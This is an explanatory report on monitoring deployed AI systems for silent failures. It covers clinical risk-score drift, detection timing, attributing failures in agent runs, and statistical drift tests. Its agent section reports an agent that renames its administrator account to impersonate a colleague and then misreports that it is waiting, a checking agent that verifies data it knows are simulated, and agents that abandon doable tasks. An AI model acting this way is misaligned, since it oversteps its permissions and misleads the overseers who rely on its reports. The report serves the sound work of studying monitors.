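# Detecting when a deployed AI system has stopped behaving as intended

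## What failure without a crash is, and why timing matters

An AI system fails silently when it keeps responding in the usual format and at the usual speed, with no error message, but its answers or actions no longer do what the people responsible for it intend. A monitor is a procedure that checks a running system for such failures and can raise an alarm. Monitoring combines statistics and machine learning with the older engineering study of dependable machines, and it covers hospital risk scores, robots, and language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Timing matters as much as accuracy, because a correct alarm can come too late to be useful.

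The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses a risk score, the Care Assessment Needs score, that shows how such a failure looks in practice. It estimates the chance that a patient will be admitted to hospital or die within the next 90 days, and it covers more than five million veterans in primary care. Developers fitted this version of the formula to records from 2016 and put it into use in January 2019. Several VA operations treat the top tenth of scores as the high-risk group. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the original formula to each year's patients from 2016 to 2020 and checked what happened to them. Of the veterans in the top tenth in 2016, 18.3% were admitted to hospital or died within 90 days. By 2020 the figure was 14.3%, and the score was flagging an estimated 18,288 more people who had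 neither event.

The formula was the same throughout, and so was its accuracy, the share of all patients whom the score classified correctly. Adding up the published rates gives 89.87% in both years, because wrongly flagged patients rose from 8.17% to 8.57% of the total while missed patients fell from 1.94% to 1.54%. The effect also showed in a VA quality measure that tracks how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care. Among those who received it, the share whom the score had wrongly flagged rose from 61.2% in 2018 to 69.1% in 2020. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the score was for, and people can reasonably disagree about when it began.

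### From fault to harm

Engineers who build dependable computers have long distinguished the cause of a failure from the failure itself. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard terms. A *fault* is the established or presumed cause of an error. An *error* is an incorrect part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *failure* is the event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. Harm is any resulting damage outside the system.

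Consider a score that warns a hospital ward when a patient is getting worse. The fault is a change in laboratory procedure that makes blood results arrive two hours late. The error is the blood result missing from the patient's record when the score runs. If the software fills the gap with a typical value and gives a sick patient a low score, the system has failed. If the ward team then leaves the patient unchecked for too long, there is harm. The early steps in this sequence do occur. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four hospital AI systems for 18 to 24 months while their models stayed the same. In the two that served acute care, recent vital signs and pending laboratory values went missing more and more often as the predicted risks became less reliable. The study included only four systems and no experiment, so it shows only an association, though the association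 held whichever system Kopanitsa left out of the analysis.

The chain can stop at any step. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never reach the user because the software overwrites them or a backup component corrects them. Avižienis and colleagues also extend the chain upwards by treating a component's failure as a fault in the larger system that contains it. A wrong score is a failure of the model but only a fault in the ward, where an attentive nurse may still catch it.

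Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, worry more about persistent failure than occasional errors in industrial systems. A model with 99% accuracy is wrong once in a hundred cases, and a well-designed plant or aircraft survives that because its designers have made sure that no single component can cause a disaster alone. But a model that stays wrong is more likely to be wrong when some other fault occurs. This argument assumes that the system can tolerate a single error, so it is much weaker for a software agent with permission to delete files, where one wrong action may be enough to cause serious harm.

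In this report, as in the literature on AI monitoring, a "silent failure" is one in which the system keeps producing output and no technical sign of the failure appears. Avižienis and colleagues use the term only for a system that delivers no service at all, and call a failure without a warning "unsignaled".

### How much time there is

A monitor prevents harm only if somebody, or some mechanism, can act on its alarm before the damage is done:

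detection delay + response time < time to harm

Detection delay is the time from onset, when the system departs from its intended behaviour, to the alarm. Response time is the time from the alarm until the system is safe again, for instance because staff have switched it off or gone back to an older version. Time to harm is the time from onset to the first irreversible damage.

```
onset             alarm          safe again         lasting damage
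  |-----------------|-----------------|--------------------|
    detection delay    response time       time to spare
  |<-------------------- time to harm -------------------->|
```

Car makers have to quantify a similar interval. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines the "fault tolerant time interval" as the minimum time between a fault and a possible hazardous event. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) explains that safety mechanisms must both detect the fault and react to it within that interval. Texas Instruments compares it to the "process safety time" of IEC 61508, another functional safety standard. Both intervals start at the fault, whereas time to harm starts at onset, which is more practical for a system whose fault may have been dormant for months.

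The end of the interval is hard to determine even for cars. Jones and colleagues report that engineers commonly judge by eye when a situation has become hazardous. They propose to inject faults, compute a hazard score from 0 to 100 based on factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility, and record how long the score takes to cross a threshold. For each hazard, they keep the shortest time. A safety mechanism that only met the average time would act too late to prevent the fastest accidents.

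In most uses of AI nobody has measured such an interval, and the surest evidence of failure is slow. That evidence is the *label*, the correct answer for a case, against which one can check a prediction. The four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed had to wait for theirs:

| What the system predicts | How far ahead | Usual wait for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 24 hours | 24 to 72 hours |
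| Sepsis | 6 to 12 hours | 3 to 14 days |
| Diagnosis in a specialist clinic | at the visit | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 30 days | 7 to 30 days |

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the clearest example. A system that predicts sepsis is supposed to warn hours ahead, but the label, which records whether the patient had it, comes days later. A monitor that waits for labels cannot help the first patient with a wrong score, only later ones, so the useful measure for this kind of monitor is how many people the failure affects before the alarm.

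In the spring of 2020, many US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system that alerts staff to possible sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) lined up the alert counts of 24 hospitals by the date of each one's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day was 9% in the week of the first case, then 11%, 15% and 21% in the next three weeks. The University of Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission because nurses complained. Detection and response together therefore took most of a month and depended on staff noticing the problem. The study did not measure whether the alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and part of the rise may have been justified. The alerts burdened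 the wards either way, because their total rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%.

### Why ordinary software monitoring misses it

Most organisations already record whether their software is up, how fast it responds, how much computing power it uses and how many requests end in an error code. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, explains why these measurements can miss a failing AI system. The behaviour of conventional software depends mainly on its code and the machines it runs on, but an AI system's behaviour also depends on what it learned in training and on the data it receives. Either can stop matching real-world conditions while the code runs without error. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the US standards institute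 NIST accordingly lists checks that a system still works as intended separately from checks that it provides consistent service.

In the example of the late blood results, every request for a score would have returned promptly with a success code. Other technical records, such as the number of missing inputs and the age of the data, would have revealed the fault, but few uptime dashboards include them.

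### Three ways the data can shift

Many silent failures begin outside the system with a *distribution shift*, a change in the statistical make-up of the data the system receives or in how inputs relate to correct answers. *Reference data*, collected while the system was known to work, provide the baseline for identifying such a change. Distribution shift has three basic forms, described here using x for the inputs and y for the correct answer.

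**The inputs change.** The distribution of inputs, P(x), shifts, but the correct answer for a given input stays the same. The hospital study *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Prostate scans made up 2% to 3% of appointments in the training years, 5% during a later live test and almost 10% by the end of the project. In the live test, the chance that the model ranked a random missed appointment above a random kept one fell from 0.65 to 0.61, partly because the mix of appointments had changed.

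**The class frequencies change.** Here P(y), the share of patients with each outcome, changes, while patients with a given outcome look the same as before. The veterans' score is largely an example of this. Admissions and deaths fell from 3.76% of patients to 2.97%, but the rule still flagged a tenth of patients. Even if the score had caught the same share of cases in 2020 as in 2016, the proportion of correct flags would have dropped from 18.2% to about 14.4%, which is nearly the whole decline. Kolla and colleagues also found marked shifts in 19 inputs, such as office visits and telehealth use, but retraining the model without the inputs they suspected did not reduce the decline. When outcomes become rarer, Bayes' rule multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, here about 0.78. The order of the patients therefore stays the same, but a record that justified a 20% risk estimate in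 2016 would justify about 16% in 2020.

**The relation between input and answer changes.** P(y | x) shifts, so the same input now has a different correct answer. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* gives the example of the pandemic, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis that the Michigan sepsis alerts depended on. This form is the hardest to detect without labels, because the inputs can look normal. Kolla and colleagues did not measure this kind of change, so the veterans' data may contain some of it too.

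These forms of shift often occur together, and a shift does not always do damage. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web shop whose logs suddenly show fewer visits by young customers. If the cause is a campaign aimed at older shoppers, the right response is to wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how young people shop, the model needs retraining. If someone has changed a data format without telling anyone, the engineers need to repair the pipeline. The logged numbers are the same in all three cases. A shift is called *harmful* when it raises the error rate beyond a stated tolerance, and some failures occur without any detectable shift.

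### What a monitor can read

For a risk score, one case is one input and one output. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a payment system, and reacting to the results. The full sequence of its steps on one task is a *run*. Naveed and colleagues point out that the final answer of a run can fail to reveal endless loops, invalid tool calls or an unsafe action that led to a correct result. Harm can also occur during a run, when the agent sends money or deletes a file, so the time to harm may be only a few steps.

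A monitor has five main sources of evidence, which become available at different times. Inputs are available before the system answers. Internal states, the numbers a model computes between input and output, are available while it is working, but only to someone with access to the model. Outputs come next. An agent also produces a log of its actions, which a monitor can read step by step before the run ends. Outcomes, including labels, usually come last and are the most direct evidence of whether the system did its job.

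### How to measure a monitor

Suppose a monitor gives each of ten runs a suspicion score. The four runs that fail get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The six that succeed get 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With an alarm threshold of 0.55, the monitor catches three of the four failures, a *true positive rate* of 75%, and wrongly interrupts one of the six good runs, a *false alarm rate* of 17%. A threshold of 0.25 would catch all four failures but interrupt three good runs, or 50%. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random failure above a random success. In this example, that happens in 20 of the 24 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect monitor would get 1.

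Real failures are usually rarer than four in ten, so a larger share of alarms will be false. If 20 of 1,000 runs fail, the same monitor, at the threshold of 0.55, will raise 15 correct alarms and about 163 false ones. In a test on 11,000 photographs, a monitor that Kaakai and Raffi built for a Renault welding line caught 90% to 100% of the blurred or badly lit ones, depending on the defect, and only a fifth to a third of its alarms were false. Test results of any kind are scarce, however. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluate it in live production.

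The same measures can also evaluate the AI system itself, but AUROC can miss a failure there. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can keep its AUROC while its probabilities become inaccurate. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports a six-year hospital simulation in which AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly above the 0.860 of the training period, while the average daily error in the bed forecast rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

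AUROC and the two rates also don't reflect when an alarm came, unless evaluators discard late ones. Evaluators who care about timing have to report it separately. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) did so for the successor to the Epic model in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They excluded every prediction made after a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and set the threshold at each of four health systems to catch 60% of cases. The median warning came 10.3 hours ahead at Oregon Health & Science University and 1.9 hours ahead at Emory, although Emory had the higher AUROC (0.90 against 0.85).

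## When did the failure begin?

Detection delay and time to harm are both measured from onset, so anyone measuring them must first determine when the system departed from its intended behaviour. A written specification can define that behaviour by listing what the system must and must not do. A measured baseline, such as the error rate in the first months of use, can also define it when combined with a tolerance, the amount of worsening that the operators accept. If there is no specification or baseline, the definition depends on the judgement of the people who use or run the system.

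The choice of standard can move the date by weeks. In spring 2020, the share of patients triggering an Epic Sepsis Model alert rose from 9% in the week of a hospital's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks later. If the specification said only that the software must alert staff whenever a patient's score crosses a threshold, then as far as anyone knows it never failed. With 9% as the baseline and a tolerance of three percentage points, the failure began in the second week after the first case, when the share reached 15%. Staff judgement gives a later date, because the University of Michigan paused its alerts only in the fourth week. The baseline gives the earliest date but also the least certain, because some of the extra alerts may have been right.

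When a baseline predates deployment, the failure may have begun before the system was first used. The baseline for the veterans' risk score is from 2016, but the score went into service in January 2019, so part of its decline may have happened in between.

### One rise in errors, several dates

A baseline and a tolerance in exact numbers still leave the date open, because an error rate has to cover some stretch of time. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use the whole stretch since release. Following a 2022 method by Podkopaev and Ramdas, they treat a shift as harmful once

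average error rate since release > baseline error rate + tolerance

Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time for its first 10,000 predictions and 10% of the time from then on, and its operators tolerate one percentage point. The current error rate passes the 6% limit at once. The average since release does not, because the good early record dilutes the new errors. After 2,500 more predictions the model has made about 500 + 250 = 750 errors in 12,500 predictions, which is exactly 6%, and only later predictions take the average over the limit. A model with just 1,000 good predictions behind it would get there after 250. In general,

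further predictions needed = good predictions so far × tolerance / (rise in error rate − tolerance)

so the longer a system has worked well, the later the same fault appears to begin. If the error rate had risen to 7% instead of 10%, the older model would have needed 10,000 more predictions.

Whether there was a failure at all can also depend on the definition. If engineers repair the model 2,000 predictions after the change, the average never reaches 6%. Under the running-average definition, no harmful shift took place and an alarm during that period would count as a false alarm, even though the model made about 100 more errors than it would have at the old rate.

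The average error rate since release is useful for raising alarms, but it is a poor way to date the start of a failure. Some averaging is necessary because a single prediction is either right or wrong, so it can't show the current error rate. An average over the latest 500 predictions would react after about 100 predictions at the new rate, but a healthy model with a 5% error rate will exceed 6% in such a window by chance about one time in eight. The average since release becomes more stable as data accumulate, which suits a sequential test, a procedure that decides after every prediction whether to raise an alarm. However, the 125 additional errors that occur before this average reaches the limit do as much damage as later ones, so the time to harm should be measured from when the current error rate becomes too high.

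### Failures that creep, come and go, or were there from the start

Now suppose the change is gradual instead of sudden, with the error rate climbing evenly from 5% to 10% over the 10,000 predictions that follow the good period. The climb starts immediately, the current rate passes 6% after 2,000 predictions, and the average since release passes 6% after about 8,600. Any of these three points could reasonably be called the onset. An engineer looking for the cause would want the start of the climb, but it is usually visible only in hindsight, when later data show that an early fluctuation was the beginning of a trend.

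A running average is even worse at detecting an intermittent failure. Suppose the error rate doubles from 5% to 10% for 100 predictions in every 1,000, perhaps because a laboratory is overloaded for a few hours each day. The overall rate is then 5.5% and never exceeds the limit, although the current rate exceeds it in every burst. Evaluators can count this as one failure with many episodes or as many failures with one onset each, but they need to choose before they can compute an average detection delay.

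A new kind of input can also expose faults that a system has had since release. Amoukou and colleagues created such faults on purpose by training models on data about house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health after removing part of it, for example 80% of the records with above-median values of one feature. They then gradually introduced the missing kind of case into the models' inputs, as if the models were in use. The models did not change during this test, so they were just as bad at those cases on the first day, when hardly any arrived.

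If a model errs on 5% of familiar cases and 45% of unfamiliar ones, its overall error rate passes 6% once unfamiliar cases exceed 2.5% of the total. The model has not changed, although a chart of the overall rate would make it look as if it had stopped working. If the specification covered the unfamiliar cases, the system departed from its intended behaviour at release, but the fault had no effect until those cases appeared. For the first person from the unfamiliar group, time to harm starts with the first wrong prediction, whatever the overall error rate. Comparing current data with reference data helps only if that group was rarer in the reference data. If its share has always been the same, only checking the model's results for that group against the specification will reveal the fault.

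### Finding the decisive step in an agent's run

Within a single agent task, too, the date of a failure depends on how failure is defined. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking Turner up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. If the specification lists permitted actions, the failure began when the agent renamed the account. If it limits idle turns, based on how long normal runs wait, the failure began somewhere in the 81 turns. A user who judges only by the result would date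 the failure to the end of the run.

Much of the research on agent failures instead uses a counterfactual definition from Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025. Under this definition, the failure begins at the *decisive step*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents, and human annotators marked the responsible agent and one decisive step in each. Of these runs, 126 are short, typically about ten steps, and 58 are longer, typically about thirty.

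Language models were at first bad at finding that step from the record of a run. The best method in the original study named it in about 25% of the short runs and 9% of the long ones. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that a rule that always names the second step, without reading the record, is right in 26% of the short runs. Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. These models named the step that annotators had chosen in 43% to 52% of short runs and 25% to 39% of long ones.

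Zheng and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers on the internal states of seven small models as the models read the runs. When asked, one of the models, Qwen 7B, identified the failing step in at most 14% of short runs, while a classifier using its internal states identified it in 48%. They conclude that models contain more information about the failing step than their answers express. However, the classifiers learned from Who&When's own labels, so some of the improvement may come from learning where annotators tend to place the failing step.

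### Could a sound step count as the decisive one?

Taken literally, the counterfactual test can place the start of a failure at a step with nothing wrong with it. Suppose an agent has to find a museum's opening hours. It sensibly searches the web at step 1, then misreads a table at step 5. If it had opened the museum's own page at step 1, it would have found the hours in one plain sentence and succeeded. Changing step 1 would have rescued the run, and step 1 is earlier than step 5, so under the test the failure begins with the search. In the extreme case, one could replace the first step of any solvable task with the finished answer, so every failure on such a task would begin at step 1.

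The word "correction" rules this out, since only a mistake can be corrected. But somebody must then decide which steps were mistakes before the counterfactual test starts, based on a specification or on judgement. The test itself can only eliminate mistakes that made no difference to the result.

Experts often disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experienced AI engineers independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one of them marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. The engineers' written explanations show that they sometimes disagreed because they expected different approaches. An engineer who expects the agents to search the web first will fault them for starting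 to write code, but one who considers both approaches acceptable will not. Because the engineers could mark as many steps as they liked, these figures measure disagreement about what was a mistake, not how often the three would have differed over the single most important step.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked annotators to identify the single step where the failure began in each of 220 failed runs. Their agreement before discussion was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also defines the start of a failure differently from earlier work, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it pass, the failure is dated to the missed check, because the system could have recovered until then.

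An invented run shows how far apart the dates can be. An agent books a trip for a meeting on 15 May:

| Step | Event | Onset according to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The agent notes the date as 14 May | Who&When: correcting this step would rescue the run |
| 6 | A checking agent, told to compare the plan with the invitation, approves it | Chen and colleagues: the last planned chance to recover has passed |
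| 7 | The agent buys a non-refundable ticket | Naagarajan and Streif: the right actions can no longer reach the goal |
| 9 | The agent tells the user that the trip is ready | A standard that looks only at the result |
| Days later | The user reads the ticket | The user's judgement |

An alarm at step 5 is three steps late by the Who&When definition and two steps early by Naagarajan and Streif's. It would also save the price of the ticket, which is what matters to the user. The two useful points for preventing harm are the first mistake, when there is something to detect, and the purchase, when the damage becomes permanent.

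Annotators may be unable to tell where a failure began if the records are incomplete. The Who&When dataset records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes it impossible to reliably trace at least 21% of its 184 failures to a step. In their own data, adding the inputs and a description of the system raised the share of steps where failures began that an automated method could identify from 17% to 30%. Letting the method re-run parts of the task raised the share to 33%.

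### Re-running the run

Most annotators never test their claims about what would have happened if part of a run had gone differently. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that researchers cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it by reading a finished record. They want researchers to restore the state in the middle of a run, change only the suspected cause, let the agent continue, and compare the result with an unchanged continuation.

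Testing a correction requires also continuing the run from the same state without it, because agents are partly random. If an agent succeeds in 30% of attempts without the correction, one success with it is weak evidence that the correction helped.

Restoring a state exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once they saved that as well, every copy matched the original. Agreement among copies therefore does not show that a state was restored correctly. The experiment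 did not use a language model, so it does not show how often such errors have led to wrong conclusions about real agents.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) dates a robot's failure by estimating its chance of success at different moments. It studies OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and an instruction into movements of a simulated robot. The researchers reset the simulation to various moments of a failed attempt and had the robot try again four times from each. The point of no return is the earliest such moment from which the estimated chance of success stays at or below 0.1. With four tries, that means the robot never succeeded from that moment or any later one tested. A robot with a 30% chance of success would still fail four times in a row 24% of the time, so each estimate is rough, though requiring all later estimates to stay low partly compensates. The method could date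 a point of no return in 25 of 51 failed attempts. Nobody has to decide which movement was a mistake, but the method marks when failure became almost certain, and a monitor should ideally raise an alarm before then.

Researchers can also cause a failure by inserting an error, so they know when it began. This makes inserted errors valuable for testing monitors. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. *AgenTracer* combines inserted faults with replay of real failures to label its training data. However, inserted errors are limited to those researchers thought of, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder to notice.

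### Failures without a decisive step

Many failed runs have no point at which the goal became impossible to reach. Naagarajan and Streif measured how many with their benchmark, SILENT-Bench. It builds on τ-bench, which tests whether an agent serving simulated customers of an airline or a shop leaves the company's database in the right state. Because the database determines success, they could check a failed run by computer. They took the run's first step, then its first two, and so on, and tested whether the correct remaining actions would still lead to the right database. A run has a decisive step if the answer changes from yes to no.

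It switched in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%. In the others the agent had simply given up, often with a polite message that passed the customer on to a human, while the task was still perfectly doable. Naagarajan and Streif call these failures *omissions*. An omission has no decisive step in their sense, so the benchmark uses the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. That is a convention, and it has odd effects on scores. In three sets of runs by Llama models, a rule that always names the last step was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of failures, more than any method that read the runs. On 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step, the best rule based on position alone scored 44%, against 42.5% for random guessing. (Chance is so high because the runs are short.)

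Another of their tests suggests that language models do poorly on this task partly because of a disagreement over what counts as the decisive step. When asked to name that step, Mistral-Small-24B, an open model, tended to pick an early cause. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs, and from 5% to 31% on another, when the prompt added that the decisive step in an omission is the point where the agent gives up.

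There is no general figure for how many agent failures have a point of no return, because the share varies with the agent, the task and the criterion used. The 11% figure comes from one agent, Llama-3.1-8B, a small, old model that failed nine times out of ten. Even for that agent, the share was 36% on airline tasks and 2% on shop tasks. On a later version of the test, GPT-4.1 had a confirmed decisive step in 63% of its failures on shop tasks and 87% on telephone company tasks. For an agent that repairs software, the share was 7.6% when the criterion was whether the reference repair made the program pass its tests again, and 52.4% when it was only whether the repair could still be applied to the code.

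An omission allows more time for detection than the other kind of failure. The goal is still reachable when the agent stops, so an alarm after the run ends can be early enough if the customer has no deadline. The remaining problem is detecting that the run failed.

### Telling an omission from a success

Naagarajan and Streif also tested monitors for this purpose, on 660 runs of which 64 had succeeded. Their main monitor reads the model's internal state just before each step, a list of 4,096 numbers for this agent. From successful runs alone it learns the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of every number. The score of step t, with internal state hₜ and d numbers in the list, is

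zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ) / σ‖ / √d

or roughly how many standard deviations the state lies from that of a normal successful run. The highest score of any step becomes the score of the run. The monitor needs no examples of failure, which is convenient because a newly deployed agent has few that anyone has labelled.

| What the monitor uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance from successful runs in internal states | 0.787 |
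| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated actions or text | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.551 |
| Judgement of a language model | 0.433 |

The judge, again Mistral-Small-24B, read the whole transcript and labelled 99% of the runs failures. Naagarajan and Streif also ranked the runs by the probability it gave to that verdict, but the ranking was no better than chance. The transcript often doesn't show whether a run failed, because some tasks require no change to the database, and a successful run can then end with the same polite hand-off as one that omitted a required change. A judge with access to the task's requirements and the database might do far better. The result covers one model and one prompt, but Naagarajan and Streif cite a separate study on the newer version of the test in which none of five judges exceeded 0.65 with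 any of five ways of prompting them.

The internal states gave the best result, with a score of 0.787, but counting steps takes almost no computation and scored nearly as well. After a statistical correction for transcript length, the internal-state score fell to 0.679. On runs in which no tool had returned an error, where failures leave the least trace, it was 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720). The score from comparing texts varied with the model that played the customers. It was 0.805 with GPT-4o in a smaller set of runs and 0.547 with an open model in a similar set, so a good result in simulation may be a poor guide to performance with real customers.

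Most alarms would be false where failures are rare. A monitor that combined internal states, text and tool errors caught 63% of failures when its threshold was set to flag 10% of good runs. At that threshold, a quarter of its alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% of its alarms would be correct if 1% failed. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to choose which runs a person should look at first. Their scores are for complete runs, and a monitor that warns during a run has less information.

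### How early the first error enters

Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. They examined 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. To annotate the runs, they used Anthropic's Claude, a language model, which read each one in full and filled in a form with 38 fields. No human annotated the same runs with the same form, so there is no measure of how far a person would agree with Claude.

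By this account, the median origin is 18% of the way through the run, and a further 67% of the run typically passes before the failure shows. In 40 of the 88 Who&When runs, the origin was the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. In 37 it came earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the marked step acted on. In the other 11 it came later, mostly because the agents had repaired the marked error and then failed because of a different one.

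The human labels may be wrong in the 37 cases with an earlier origin. If a correct plan would have saved the run, the plan was the decisive step as Who&When defines it. Either the annotators marked the point where the error became obvious, or a better plan would not have been enough. Nobody has re-run these cases to find out which.

A failure may also have more than one beginning. In 34 of the 95 runs, Claude found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure, so correcting the first might not have saved the run. Naagarajan and Streif studied TRAIL, a collection of 143 agent runs with errors marked by people, and found that 81% of the runs have more than one marked error and the average run has four. A failure can also begin outside the agents. Using a plain text search, Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 long runs in Who&When ended when a content filter at the model's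 provider blocked the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator, most often the one that browses the web.

The finding most relevant to monitoring is that in 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something already in the record contradicted the error before the failure. In 32 of those, the contradiction was there when the error occurred. In 60 of the 68, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs one acknowledged the problem and carried on. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a sign of trouble, they mostly tried again or changed the plan, and no response fully removed the mistaken belief or data.

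This suggests that a monitor could often raise an alarm close to the first error, with most of the run still to go. We don't know how many false alarms it would raise, because Wang and colleagues studied only failures, and Claude knew the runs had failed when it looked for an error. Successful runs also contain contradictions and skipped checks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp quote an earlier study of multi-agent systems in which verification failures were frequent even in successful runs.

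## Comparing today's data with the data the system was built on

Labels often come too late to give a warning, but a system's inputs and outputs are available at once. Many monitors therefore check whether recent inputs or outputs still resemble the reference data. If they don't, the system is working under conditions in which nobody has tested it, and its old error rate may no longer apply. Engineers often call such a change *drift*. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, reduce the method to one rule, which is to raise an alarm if

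distance(reference data, recent data) > threshold

### From raw data to an alarm

Engineers first choose whether to compare the system's inputs, its outputs or the internal states in between. They also decide how much recent data to use, for example the last 14 days.

Next, the engineers reduce each case to a smaller set of numbers. An X-ray image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 numbers, most of which are uninformative on their own. An *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to compress images and restore them, can replace the pixels with a few hundred numbers. Alternatively, the engineers can use the deployed model's outputs. If it gives a probability for each of 14 diseases, every image becomes 14 numbers.

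They then compute a distance. For a single number, such as a patient's age, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic:

Z = largest value of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)| over all z

Here F_ref(z) is the share of reference cases with a value of z or less, and F_new(z) is the same share among recent cases. Suppose the reference data contain ten patients aged 34, 41, 48, 52, 57, 61, 66, 70, 75 and 82, and the ten most recent patients are 22, 27, 31, 36, 39, 45, 50, 58, 63 and 71. At four of these ages, the shares are:

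| Age | Reference patients this old or younger | Recent patients this old or younger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0% | 30% | 30 points |
| 39 | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| 50 | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| 63 | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

No age has a larger gap than 40 points, so Z = 0.4.

The last step is to compare Z with a threshold, because two groups of ten will differ by chance even if nothing has changed. To measure this chance variation, a program can pool the 20 ages, split them at random into two groups of ten many times, and compute Z for each split. About 42% of random splits give a Z of 0.4 or more. This share is the *p-value*, and 0.42 is weak evidence of a change, even though the recent patients are 14 years younger on average. Monitors commonly raise an alarm when the p-value falls below 0.05, which requires a Z of 0.7 with ten patients per group, about 0.19 with 100, and 0.02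 with 10,000.

Statisticians call this comparison a two-sample test. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that hospitals should monitor AI with such tests instead of relying on manual checks and coarse averages.

### Comparing whole cases

A monitor can run the KS test on each numeric feature separately, but every extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. The *Bonferroni correction* compensates by dividing the 0.05 limit by the number of tests. Separate tests can also miss a change in how features occur together. For example, if high blood pressure becomes less common in old patients and more common in young ones, the distributions of age and blood pressure may both stay the same.

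*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole cases instead. It uses a measure of similarity between two cases a and b, usually exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ), which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. The number σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Then

MMD² = average similarity of two reference cases + average similarity of two recent cases − 2 × average similarity of a reference case and a recent case

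If pairs within each group have an average similarity of 0.6 and mixed pairs 0.5, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If nothing has changed, mixed pairs are about as similar as pairs within each group, and MMD² is close to zero. The threshold again comes from random splits.

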